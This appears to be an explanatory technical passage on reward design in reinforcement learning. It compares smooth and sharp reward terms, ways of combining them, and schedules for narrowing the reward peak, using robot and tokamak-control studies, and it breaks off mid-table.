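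With the sharp reward, the unmodified Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quote, but Qwen2.5-7B stalled at 10.2% on the equation despite starting slightly higher, at 3.9%. Rare success therefore can't fully explain the stall.

The equation experiment's conditions were also close to ideal for a graded reward. It used a single problem, and the reward's designer needed a worked solution and had to know the most tempting wrong answer. Since the model was trained and tested on the same problem, the 92.2% doesn't show that it got better at equations in general.

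### Why shaping can speed up learning

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explained the benefit of shaping with what they called the reward horizon. Roughly, this is the number of decisions an agent must make before it receives accurate feedback on the first of them. If the horizon is H, an agent can find the best action in any state that matters by looking only H steps ahead. (Their formal definition also requires that the best plan stands out clearly enough from its rivals, relative to the randomness in the returns.)

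If the smooth term rewards the robot hand at every step and nothing blocks its way, the horizon is 1, because the best command is the one that brings the hand closest to the target. With only the sharp term, the hand gets no feedback until it reaches the target. A smooth term applied only at the end of the episode doesn't shorten the horizon either. Attempts still differ in reward, but the agent has to work out which of its many actions caused the difference.

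Laud and DeJong designed a simple algorithm that tries every plan within the horizon, settles on the best first action, and moves on to the next state. Its learning time grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. With four possible actions and no randomness, a horizon of 1 gives 4 plans to compare, a horizon of 5 gives 1,024, and a horizon of 15 gives more than a billion.

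They also ran an experiment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. A simulated two-legged walker took about 30 actions per episode and received a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research. They paid this reward after every action, or held it back and paid the average after every 5 or 15 actions. The walker took this long to reach an average distance of 11 metres:

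| Shaping reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each figure is the average of ten runs. The slowdown is much milder than the exponential growth in the theorem, as expected, since Q-learning doesn't try every plan. The experiment also changed the amount of shaping reward along with the delay. Giving the average instead of the sum meant that the walker with a delay of 15 received only about a fifteenth as much shaping reward in total, so some of the slowdown may have come from the weaker signal rather than the delay.

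Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much exploration shaping can save. Without any hint about where the reward is, even a good exploration method has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. In their analysis the hint is a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function V\*, accurate to within a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

They added the hint to an existing algorithm that gives a bonus for rarely tried actions. Their version shrinks the bonus in states with a low Ṽ and caps its estimate of a state's value at βṼ.

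Suppose an agent at a junction could get a return of 0.8 by going left, and Ṽ is 0.4 for the state on the right. The upper limit on that state's value is β times Ṽ. If β is 1.5, the limit is 0.6, so the agent soon stops going right and never explores anything reachable only that way. If β is 3, the limit is 1.2 and the agent can't rule out the right side. The main term in the bound on the total reward lost during learning depends on the number of states the agent can't rule out in this way, rather than the total number of states.

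Experiments in small simulated mazes matched the theory. Shaping helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because it could ignore the half leading away from the goal. It helped much less when the agent started at the opposite end, because the whole corridor lay between it and the goal. Inaccurate shaping slowed learning considerably in corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid unless it was very inaccurate.

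This does not prove that adding a smooth term to a reward speeds up learning. In their algorithm, the estimate affects the exploration bonus and the upper limit on values, but not the reward itself. The bonus fades as the agent gathers experience, so the estimate does not bias the final policy as long as the upper limit is never below the true value. The estimates in the mazes were also favourable, because the researchers made them by multiplying the true values by random factors. This avoided the consistently misleading errors that real smooth terms often have.

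### Flat far from the goal

The bell-shaped curve exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error, is a popular smooth term in robotics because it always stays between 0 and 1. But it gives useful guidance only over a limited range of errors. Its slope with respect to e is

dr/de = −(2e/σ²) · exp(−e²/σ²)

Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, writes the size of this slope in terms of x = e²/σ². Since e = σ√x, it becomes

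|dr/de| = (2/σ) · √x · exp(−x)

To find the steepest point, differentiate √x · exp(−x) with respect to x. The result is exp(−x) · (1/(2√x) − √x), which is zero when x = 1/2. The curve is therefore steepest at an error of 0.71σ and flattens out on both sides:

| x | Error | For σ = 30 cm | Reward | Slope relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 cm | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1σ | 3 cm | 0.99 | 23% |
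| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 21 cm | 0.61 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 1.58σ | 47 cm | 0.082 | 30% |
| 5 | 2.24σ | 67 cm | 0.007 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 3σ | 90 cm | 0.0001 | 0.09% |

Policy gradient methods never compute this slope, but it still matters to them because it determines how much the reward differs between similar attempts. At 21 cm, ending 2 cm closer earns the robot hand an extra 0.057. At 67 cm, the same improvement earns 0.002. If the reward also contains a motor penalty that varies by 0.01 from one attempt to the next, the improvement is very hard to detect. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it scales up the variation in the penalty as well.)

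σ = 30 cm works reasonably well because the slope at 50 cm, where the hand starts, is 24% of its peak. With σ = 10 cm, the reward at the start would be about 10⁻¹¹, and the smooth term would help no more than the sharp one.

Chen applies the reward to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that learns to imitate 40 recorded motion clips. Training differentiates the reward through a learned model of the robot's physics, so the reward's slope directly affects every update. Chen's policy outputs a correction to the recorded pose instead of a complete pose. The correction is close to zero at the start, so training begins near the recorded motion, where the curves are steep. Without this design, the policy needed 1,751 training iterations to reach the target score instead of 1,422, or 23% more (averaged over three runs). Starting near the right pose probably helps in other ways too, so avoiding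 the flat part of the curve may not account for all of the difference.

A plain distance penalty, −e, avoids this problem because its slope is the same everywhere. But it has no lower limit, so a single attempt that ends far from the target can produce a very large negative reward.

### Flat again at the goal

The top row of the table shows that the slope is also zero when the error is zero. This can be harmful even though the agent has already reached its target. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) shows why, using a simulated humanoid robot that should stand still when commanded to move at zero speed.

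Let v ≥ 0 be the speed at which the robot drifts forward, and let g(v) be the effect of drifting on everything else in the return. For example, stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. The total is

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

The slope of the bell curve is −(2v/σ²) · exp(−v²/σ²), which is 0 at v = 0, so the slope of f there is g′(0). If g′(0) is positive, however small, f rises as v increases from zero, so standing still is not the best behaviour.

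At small speeds, the curve loses about v²/σ² while the other incentive gains about g′(0) · v, so the gain is larger than the loss when v is small enough. The best speed is roughly g′(0) · σ²/2, which means a weak incentive causes only a small drift, but the drift grows with the square of the curve's width σ.

This is also why a small motor penalty can make the robot hand stop short of the target under the smooth term alone. With a penalty of 0.005 per centimetre and σ = 30 cm, the best stopping point is about 2.3 cm away.

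Bora solves this by adding a penalty proportional to the absolute speed, −λ|v|. Unlike the bell curve, this penalty has a slope of −λ immediately to the right of zero. The total slope there is g′(0) − λ. If λ is larger than g′(0), this slope is negative, so standing still is better than any small drift.

In Bora's simulation σ was 0.5 m/s, so the bell curve still gave a reward of 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s. A policy trained with it crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. After Bora added the absolute-value cost with a weight of 1.5, active only for those commands, the drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The size of the improvement is unclear because Bora gives no measured drift for the earlier policy, and the 0.2 m/s is only an illustration. If the bell curve has a weight of 1, 0.2 m/s would be the best speed only if drifting added about 1.4 units of reward per m/s, which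 is a strong incentive. The evidence also comes from one simulated robot and one training run, though the proof doesn't depend on these results.

The absolute-value cost is also a smooth term, but it has a corner at zero instead of a flat top. So the flat top is a weakness of the bell curve, not of smooth terms in general.

The problem is extreme when the reward has no term for some part of the robot, and so is flat however that part moves. Bora at one point removed the penalty on twisting the waist. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit for every step of the test, because nothing in the reward offset whatever small advantage twisting gave. This fault was not apparent from the logged statistics, in which the policy with the twisted waist had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

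### When getting closer leads to a dead end

A smooth term can mislead when there is a screen between the robot hand and the target. The hand can move straight ahead until it presses against the screen, 10 cm from the target, where the smooth term is 0.895. To get around the edge, it first has to back away to 40 cm from the target, where the term is 0.17. Every small change to the policy lowers the reward, so training keeps the hand against the screen. This policy is a local optimum, which means it is better than all similar policies but not the best overall.

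Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Keeping Your Distance*, using a reward of 1 if the agent ends the episode at the goal and −d otherwise, where d is the remaining distance. This hybrid reward is always highest when the agent reaches the goal, but an agent trained with PPO did not reach the goal of a small two-dimensional maze in any of five runs. It learned to go to the end of a corridor that came close to the goal but did not lead there. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot got stuck behind the wall in the same way.

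A distance term can mislead an agent even when no wall is in the way. In another task, the agent moved around a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, all switched off, and had to switch on the right ones to copy a pattern. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. The agent never needs to increase this distance to solve the task, yet it made no progress. If the pattern has 20 lit pixels, for example, switching on a random pixel is a mistake 149 times out of 169. An untrained agent therefore loses reward on average when it switches pixels on, and it learned to stop doing so before it could learn which pixels were right. Similarly, an agent that had to copy a structure in the video game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw a similar failure in their experiments, where simulated arms learned not to touch the box.

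How often the reward arrived also mattered here. A version of Q-learning gradually learned the pixel task when it received the distance reward at every step, but never learned it when the same reward came only at the end. This fits Laud and DeJong's idea of the reward horizon. A shorter delay would not help the hand behind the screen, because the feedback at each step would still reward pressing forward.

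Trott and colleagues propose a method called Sibling Rivalry, which uses the agent's own attempts to find the dead ends. The agent makes two attempts with the same start and the same goal. An attempt that fails receives

min(0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to where the other attempt ended))

so it pays to end near the goal, but also to end far from the other attempt. Suppose there is a dead end 2 metres from the goal. If both attempts end there, each receives −2. If one of them ends elsewhere, 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the dead end, it receives −5 + 4 = −1. The agent has now gained by leaving the dead end, although it finished further from the goal. The attempt that ended closer to the goal is a likely sign of a dead end, so the method usually leaves it out of the update unless it succeeded or the two attempts ended near each other.

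Once both attempts regularly end near the goal, the two distances in the formula almost cancel, leaving a reward close to the plain sharp one. With this method, PPO solved the two-dimensional maze in all five runs. Hindsight experience replay, which needs no distance reward, solved the maze in only one of five runs, although it learned the pixel task quickly.

The designer must choose one setting, which is how near each other the two attempts must end for the one closer to the goal to count in the update. If the limit is too strict, the agent explores widely but makes slow progress towards the goal, and if it is too loose, the agent gets stuck as before. In a long U-shaped maze, where almost every position scores worse than the dead end, only a narrow range of values worked.

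## Ways of combining the two in one formula

A sharp term has no slope away from the goal, and a smooth term often has very little slope at the goal. A designer who wants a slope in both places can combine the two terms in one formula. The result depends on the shape of each term, whether the designer adds or multiplies them, and how often the agent receives each one.

### A quadratic plus a logarithm

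Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, taught a PR2, a research robot with arms and grippers, to fit tight parts together. It stacked Lego blocks, pushed the wheels into a toy airplane and threaded wooden rings onto a peg. To define a goal, a person only had to put the object where it should end up. At every time step the robot then paid a cost based on the distance d from that position:

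cost = w·d² + v·log(d² + α)

with w = v = 1 and α = 10⁻⁵. A cost is a negative reward, so lower is better. The distance d combines the errors of two or three points on the object, which means that it also grows when the object is tilted.

The quadratic part alone was generally inadequate, according to Levine and colleagues, because it hardly penalises small errors, and these tasks need very precise placement. The slope of the full cost is

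2wd + 2vd/(d² + α)

With d in metres, this gives:

| Distance | Slope of d² alone | Slope of the full cost | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 10 cm | 0.2 | 20 | −4.6 |
| 1 cm | 0.02 | 182 | −9.1 |
| 3 mm | 0.006 | 316 | −10.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −11.5 |

The full cost gets steeper as the object approaches the target, even though its quadratic part gets flatter. This is because the logarithmic part falls by about the same amount each time the distance shrinks by the same factor. It falls by 4.6 between 1 m and 10 cm, and by almost as much again between 10 cm and 1 cm.

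Without the constant α, the cost would fall to minus infinity at d = 0, and a single step exactly on target would outweigh all the others. The slope of the logarithmic part, 2d/(d² + α), is largest at d = √α, which is 3.2 mm here, and drops to zero at the target, so √α works as a tolerance. For a tolerance of 1 mm, α would be 10⁻⁶ and the peak slope would rise from 316 to 1,000.

With these weights and d in metres, the logarithm has a larger slope than the quadratic at every distance below about 1 m. It therefore provides most of the long-range guidance as well as the precise placement that Levine and colleagues attribute to it. They describe the quadratic as the part that brings the object near the target quickly. The logarithm is better described as a smooth term that stays useful down to a few millimetres than as a sharp one, because in the rough test used earlier it rises from 10% to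 90% between 56 cm and 5 mm.

These slopes matter more here than they would for policy gradient because the training method differentiates the cost. It fits a linear model of the robot's motion around the latest attempts, then uses the slope and curvature of the cost to compute a better controller.

Each task took 20 to 25 attempts and about ten minutes, including three or four minutes of robot motion. The Lego controller still succeeded in 5 of 5 trials when the experimenters shifted the target by 1 cm without giving it the new position. A straight path planned in advance succeeded in 5 of 5 trials without the shift and 0 of 5 with it. This test compares the controller with motion planning, not with another cost, so it doesn't show how much the logarithm contributed. The logarithm also doesn't help with dead ends. To insert a shoe tree into a shoe, the robot needed an extra waypoint from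 the user to avoid placing it on top of the shoe.

### A wide kernel plus a narrow one, or a bonus

Another option is to add two bell curves of different widths:

r = a·exp(−d²/σ₁²) + b·exp(−d²/σ₂²)

For the robot hand, let σ₁ be 30 cm as before, σ₂ be 2 cm, and both weights be 1. The slopes, in reward per centimetre, are:

| Distance to target | Wide kernel (30 cm) | Narrow kernel (2 cm) |
|---|---|---|
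| 50 cm | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 0.020 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 2 cm | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.001 | 0.23 |

The narrow kernel provides most of the slope near the target, where the wide one flattens out. Both are flat at zero error, but the narrow one curves so much more tightly that this has little effect on where the hand stops. A motor penalty of 0.005 per centimetre made the hand stop 2.3 cm short with the wide kernel alone, but only 0.1 mm short with both.

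Unlike the logarithm, two kernels cover only two scales and can leave a gap between them. If the narrow kernel were 3 mm wide instead of 2 cm, the total slope 1 cm from the target would be only 0.0025, less than the motor penalty, and the hand could stop before it reached the narrow peak. But the sum of two kernels always stays between 0 and a + b, so no single step can dominate the total reward.

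A designer can also replace the narrow kernel with a bonus for an exact hit. The agent still has to hit the target by chance before it can learn from the bonus, but the smooth term makes such hits more likely. In one dimension, once the smooth term brings the hand's average landing point within 2 cm of the target, action noise of 1 cm produces a hit about 16% of the time.

The bonus lets the designer state the tolerance directly, which is convenient when the task specifies one. But a hit at 9 mm gets the same bonus as a hit at 1 mm, whereas the narrow kernel would give the closer hit a higher reward.

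Several of the hybrid rewards in earlier sections combine a smooth term with a bonus. The combination worked well in Clay and colleagues' equation experiment, but it doesn't protect against a misleading smooth term, as Trott and colleagues' maze agents showed.

### A kernel plus an unbounded penalty

Bell curves have the opposite weakness far from the target, where their slope almost disappears. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, dealt with this by subtracting a quadratic penalty. They trained walking controllers for three humanoid robots (two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the smaller Unitree G1), starting with a policy that imitates recorded human motion. For each quantity it tracks, such as the joint positions or the speed of the torso, the policy receives

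c · (5·exp(−e/10) − e²)

Here c is a weight and e is the size of the error divided by how much that quantity normally varies in the recording. This puts radians and metres per second on a common scale and makes the same error count for more in a calm motion than in a lively one. A lower limit on the divisor keeps nearly motionless recordings from producing extreme values.

Leaving out c, the reward falls with increasing error at a rate of

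0.5·exp(−e/10) + 2e

At an error of e = 3, the reward curve has a steepness of 6.4, compared with only 0.0007 for a bell curve with σ = 1. The penalty therefore still gives a badly placed robot an incentive to return, and this incentive grows with the error. The reward is 5 at zero error, crosses zero near e = 2 and falls to −22 at e = 5.

An unbounded penalty could produce very large negative rewards, but training ends an episode when the robot strays too far from the reference. For the G1, the limits are errors of 0.3 m in torso height and 0.6 radians in tilt.

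The penalty is flat at zero error, but the exponential has a corner there, with a slope of 0.5, because it contains e rather than e². This corner is much like that of the absolute-value cost Bora used to stop a robot from drifting. Above an error of about 0.24, the penalty is steeper than the exponential.

This formula has no sharp part, although it looks like a sharp peak on top of a broad penalty. The exponential is still at 90% of its maximum when e = 1. Besides the corner, it mainly adds an offset of nearly 5, which keeps the reward positive when tracking is reasonably good. The sign matters in any task where a failure ends the episode, because an agent that received a negative reward at every step could raise its return by falling over quickly. Zhang and colleagues also add a constant survival reward of 30 per step, which they say discourages early termination and keeps the total positive.

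Later in training, the robot also has to follow random speed commands. For these they use an ordinary bell curve, exp(−e²/0.25), where e is now the speed error in metres per second. An error of 1.5 m/s gives a reward of only 0.0001, so a robot that started that far from the commanded speed would get almost no guidance. They start each episode from a recorded pose whose speed is close to the command. They say they do this to stay near motions the policy has already learned and to prevent early falls, but it also keeps the robot out of the flat part of the curve.

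In simulation, the imitating policy for the G1 had an average joint error of 0.033 radians, or about 1.9 degrees, over eight motions. This accuracy can't be attributed to the reward's shape alone, because training also used an artificial force to help hold up the robot's torso and adjusted that force according to how well the robot tracked.

### Products and smooth minima

In a sum, one good component can make up for a bad one, which is a problem if the task fails whenever any component fails. For example, a plasma in the right place but with the wrong shape may still touch the wall.

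Multiplying the components avoids this, and so does taking something close to their minimum. A common smooth version of the minimum is a weighted average of the components xᵢ,

S = Σ xᵢ·exp(αxᵢ) / Σ exp(αxᵢ)

With α = 0, this is the ordinary mean. A large positive α gives almost the maximum, and a large negative α almost the minimum. Take two components with scores of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Rule | Reward | Change if 0.1 rises to 0.2 | Change if 0.9 rises to 1.0 |
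|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Product | 0.09 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Smooth minimum, α = −5 | 0.114 | +0.106 | −0.005 |

When the reward is the mean of the two components, the agent gains equally from improving either one and will probably work on whichever is easier. Under the other two rules, nearly all the gain comes from improving the worse component.

Products become very strict as the number of components grows. If ten components each score 0.3, their mean and smooth minimum are both 0.3, but their product is 0.000006. When bell curves are multiplied, their exponents add up, so n equal errors e give exp(−n·e²/σ²), a single bell curve with its width divided by √n. Twenty-five smooth terms with a width of 30 cm therefore act like one term with a width of 6 cm. With enough smooth terms, the product becomes so sharp that an untrained agent may be unable to learn from it.

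The smooth minimum has a different fault. Improving the better component can lower the reward slightly, as in the last cell of the table. This happens whenever a component is more than 1/|α|, here 0.2, above the weighted average, because its weight then shrinks faster than its score grows. If the worse component is stuck at 0.1, the reward is highest (0.156) when the other is at about 0.36, and it drops to 0.110 when the other is perfect. An agent that cannot fix its worst component therefore has a small incentive to make the others worse. With a product, raising one factor never lowers the reward.

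Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a smooth minimum to train controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Their controllers read magnetic sensors and command 18 coils 4,000 times a second. The reward has three components, one each for the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and its X-point (a point on the boundary where it crosses itself). Each component converts a distance Δ in centimetres into a score:

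f(Δ) = 2 / (1 + 19^(Δ/8))

The score is 1 at zero distance, 0.37 at 4 cm and 0.1 at 8 cm. It falls most steeply at the target, unlike a bell curve, which is flat at its peak. The score is nearly flat beyond 16 cm, but episodes end at that distance during training.

They combined the three scores with a "smooth maximum" whose parameter is −5, so that the smallest score counts most. They don't give the formula. If it is the weighted average above, the controllers could increase their reward by lowering the good scores whenever one score was far below the others. This was probably a minor problem in training, because the controllers reached 70–80% of the maximum return, and at that level the scores can't usually be far apart.

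On the real machine, the later controllers kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most cases and the centre within 0.7 cm. The X-point was off by about 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically, so one component remained much worse than the rest, even though the reward was designed to prevent that. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the electric current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point's position and was not controlled in training. A reward can only direct the agent towards weaknesses that show up in the simulator. The researchers report no comparison of the smooth minimum with a mean or a product, so its benefit is untested here.

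### Separate value functions

The constructions so far give the agent one number per step. But some terms arrive much more rarely than others, which makes the sum hard for a critic (the network that estimates the expected return) to predict.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, faced this problem when teaching a Unitree G1 robot to vary a single recorded motion. From one recording of a jump, for example, the robot had to learn longer and shorter jumps. The researchers picked a few keyframes, such as take-off and landing, and moved the landing point. The reward had a global group of terms, which scored where the robot's body was in the room only at the keyframes, and a local group, which scored its posture at every step.

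The keyframes leave the robot free to decide how to travel between them. This is useful because stretching the recorded path can produce a physically impossible jump, and a global reward at every step would still push the robot to follow it. The groups of terms in this reward differ in how often they give reward, not in how steeply they rise. But a success bonus combined with a per-step distance term puts the critic in the same position.

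Huang and colleagues train one critic for each group. The local critic learns to predict frequent small rewards, and the global critic learns to predict a few large ones. With a single critic, an error in predicting a large keyframe reward could hide the small differences in posture.

Using two critics instead of one does not change the task. Two perfect critics would together give the same advantages as one perfect critic, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The benefit has to come from better estimates while the critics are still learning.

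But the result can change if the training code also rescales each group's advantages to a standard size before combining them. As in GRPO, the original magnitudes then don't affect how much each group counts relative to the others, which depends only on the weights applied afterwards. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in *HuMBLE*, where some simulated robots imitate recordings and others follow speed commands. They normalise the two sets' advantages separately because the rewards may differ in scale, and they use a single critic with an extra input that identifies the task.

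In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared their full method with a version that gave the global reward at every step:

| Global reward | Success | Error at keyframes | Posture error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At keyframes only | 86.8% | 95 mm | 30 mm |
| At every step | 88.0% | 115 mm | 36 mm |

They conclude that the keyframe version is consistently better. It was more accurate, but its overall success rate was slightly lower, and on the harder variations it succeeded 74.2% of the time against 78.0%. (An attempt counted as a success if the average body error stayed below 1 m at every keyframe, so the criterion was loose.)

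The full method also lets the robot change the speed of the motion. Without this, the keyframe version had a larger error at keyframes (200 mm) than a rival method that tracked an artificially stretched motion at every step (134 mm). But in high jumps on the physical robot, the keyframe version without speed changes succeeded in 6 of 6 easier trials and 3 of 6 harder ones, while the rival succeeded once in the easier trials and never in the harder ones. These samples are small, but they fit the explanation that stretched motions can be physically impossible. None of the experiments tested the method without the second critic, so they don't show whether it helped.

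### Which term dominates

However the terms are combined, each one contributes to the return roughly its weight times its typical size times the number of steps on which the agent receives it.

Suppose an episode of the robot hand lasts 100 steps and the hand is inside the target for the last 50. The smooth term averages 0.8 per step, for a total of 80. If the sharp term gives 1 only at the end, it makes up about 1% of the return. With the same formula and weights, if it gives 1 on every step inside the target, it adds 50 and makes up 38%.

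Huang and colleagues give their keyframe rewards larger weights to compensate for their rarity. The tracking terms in the global group have weights of 10, 10 and 5, while those in the local group have weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and they then halve the whole local group. If each score is at most 1 and the weights apply directly to the rewards, one perfect keyframe is worth 25 and one step of perfect posture is worth 1. The robot takes 50 steps per second, so a perfect keyframe is worth half a second of perfect posture, and four keyframes would balance the two groups in a two-second motion. A failure that ends the episode carries a penalty of 200, equal to the reward for eight perfect keyframes.

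Discounting also favours terms that arrive early and often. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 63 over 100 steps, but a bonus at the end is discounted to 37% of its size, so it would have to be 173 to match. The plasma controllers used γ = 0.9, which discounts a reward 100 steps away to about 0.003% of its size. A bonus at the end of a long episode would have no practical effect there, but a score at every step works well.

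A reward term can make up a large share of the return without having a large influence on learning. On the G1, the tracking terms in *HuMBLE* add up to at most 17.5 per step, while the survival reward is 30. Every robot that stays up receives the same 30, so the survival reward cannot favour one way of walking over another. It matters when a robot falls, because with γ = 0.99 and a long episode still ahead, the fall forfeits about 3,000 in survival reward. By comparison, permanently reducing one of the tracking errors from 1 to 0 gains about 150.

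A term's influence on learning therefore depends on how much it varies between the current policy's attempts. This also explains why a simple sum of a smooth and a sharp term often works without any schedule. Far from the target, the robot hand's attempts differ only in the smooth term, and within about 2 cm of it they differ almost entirely in the sharp term. As the hand improves, the sharp term becomes the main influence even though the weights stay the same. Engineers can check this during training by logging the spread of each term across a batch as well as its average.

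Designers can also change how often each term applies, without changing its weight. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of simulated robots that imitated recordings, while the rest followed speed commands. A larger imitation share brought the motion closer to the recordings but made the robot worse at matching the commanded speed. Without any imitation, the robot developed a wobbly torso and swung its arms unnaturally. A robot trained only to imitate fell when told to step sideways, which the recordings rarely showed. They settled on an even split between imitation and command-following.

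Finding good weights by trial can take a lot of computing. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) compared 13 ways of controlling a robot arm in reaching and pushing tasks, using 250 trained agents. Before that, they trained more than 20,000 agents in simulation and tested more than 1,500 on the real robot to tune settings such as learning rates, reward scales and reward terms, and to match the simulator to the robot. They also found that the total reward per episode (the return) did not directly reflect the success rate. Comparing returns is even less informative when the weights change, because doubling a weight can raise the return without changing what the robot does.

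## How narrow the peak should be, and whether to narrow it during training

When a reward peaks at the goal, the designer has to choose how wide to make the peak. A wide peak is easy for an untrained agent to find, but it barely rewards the last small improvement. Narrowing the peak rewards precision, but an agent that starts far from the goal may then get almost no reward.

For the bell curve exp(−e²/σ²), the best width at a given error e follows from the slope, (2e/σ²) · exp(−e²/σ²). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to σ gives −2/σ + 2e²/σ³, which is zero when σ = e. The reward therefore responds most strongly to a small improvement when its width equals the agent's current error. Other widths do worse:

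| Width σ | Slope relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 10e | 2.7% |
| 3e | 27% |
| e | 100% |
| e/2 | 20% |
| e/3 | 0.3% |

The robot hand would need a width of 50 cm at the start and 1 cm near the target, so no single width is best throughout. In the table, a peak three times too wide keeps about a quarter of the slope, while one three times too narrow loses nearly all of it, so a designer who is unsure of the right width should choose a wider one.

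### Too flat and too peaked

Vona and Lauga (2021), in *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning*, varied the sharpness of a reward and left everything else alone. They simulated a four-roll mill, a device in which four rotating cylinders stretch a drop of liquid floating between them. The flow tends to carry the drop away from the centre, so the agent has to keep adjusting the cylinders' speeds. After each adjustment it receives

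exp(−p(1 − cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the drop's movement and the straight line to the centre. The parameter p sets how peaked the reward is:

| Direction of movement | p = 0.01 | p = 1 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° off | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 90° off | 0.990 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Directly away | 0.980 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |

With p = 0.01, the reward differed too little between good and bad actions. With p = 10, the reward was equally low for all bad actions, which hindered exploration. Values from 0.5 to 1.5 gave very similar results, so p did not need precise tuning within that range.

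Learning may have failed at p = 0.01 partly because the differences in reward were too small. For small p the reward is almost exactly 1 − p(1 − cos θ), so reducing p keeps the ranking of directions but shrinks the differences between them. Vona and Lauga used an algorithm that does not rescale rewards, and they found that its step sizes affected learning speed more than any other parameter. A method that normalises advantages would probably learn better from a flat reward. It would help less at p = 10, where the differences among bad actions are negligible compared with those among good ones. The useful values of p don't carry over to a distance reward, because the peak here is over directions.

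### Holding a plasma and reshaping one

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tested both how wide the peak should be and when to narrow it. They trained controllers for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each controller receives 92 sensor readings and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. The comparisons below all come from simulation.

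Their reward converts each error x into a score:

min(1, 2 / (1 + 19^((x − good)/(bad − good))))

The score is 1 when the error is at or below "good" and 0.1 when it equals "bad". With "good" set to 0, this is the curve that Subbotin and colleagues later used on DIII-D.

In the easier task, the plasma starts in its target shape and the controller only has to keep it there. Tracey and colleagues compared three rewards for the shape error. The baseline, taken from an earlier project, had good = 0.5 cm and bad = 5 cm (assuming their parameters are in metres). The narrow reward had good = 0 and bad = 2.5 cm. The scheduled reward also had good = 0, but its bad value shrank from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over 6 million policy updates, about 60% of training, after which it was identical to the narrow reward.

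| Error | Baseline | Narrow | Schedule at its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.10 |

They trained five controllers with each reward. The averages, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Reward | Shape error (cm) | Error in plasma current (%) |
|---|---|---|
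| Baseline | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Narrow | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Scheduled | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The narrow reward cut the shape error by 65%. Narrow rewards are hard to learn from when the agent is far from the target, but that did no harm here because the plasma began at the target. Some of the improvement may come from moving the good value, the error at which the score is highest, rather than from the narrower width. The baseline score reaches its maximum at 0.5 cm, and the baseline controllers ended with an average error of 0.567 cm, so they had little to gain by reducing the error further.

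That can't explain why the scheduled reward did not significantly improve on the baseline. It had good = 0 throughout and ended in exactly the same form as the narrow reward.

Tracey and colleagues suggest that the changing reward interfered with the critic's learning. A plasma 2.5 cm out of shape scores 0.65 at the start of the schedule and 0.10 at the end, so the critic has to learn a different value for the same state as training goes on. The critic also learned partly from past steps stored in a replay buffer, and rewards computed with the wider peak stayed there until the buffer discarded them. None of the critic's inputs indicated which version of the reward applied.

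Reduced exploration may also have contributed. The random noise in the actions generally shrinks as this algorithm trains, so the agent was trying fewer new things by the time a high reward required precision. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation. Recomputing the stored rewards whenever the width changed would have tested part of the first explanation, but the researchers left the old values in place.

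The harder task was to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points close together. The controller has to establish the two points some distance apart and then bring them together. This time the researchers changed the reward for the X-points' position, using the same baseline and narrow settings:

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
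| Narrow from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |
| Baseline, then narrow | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
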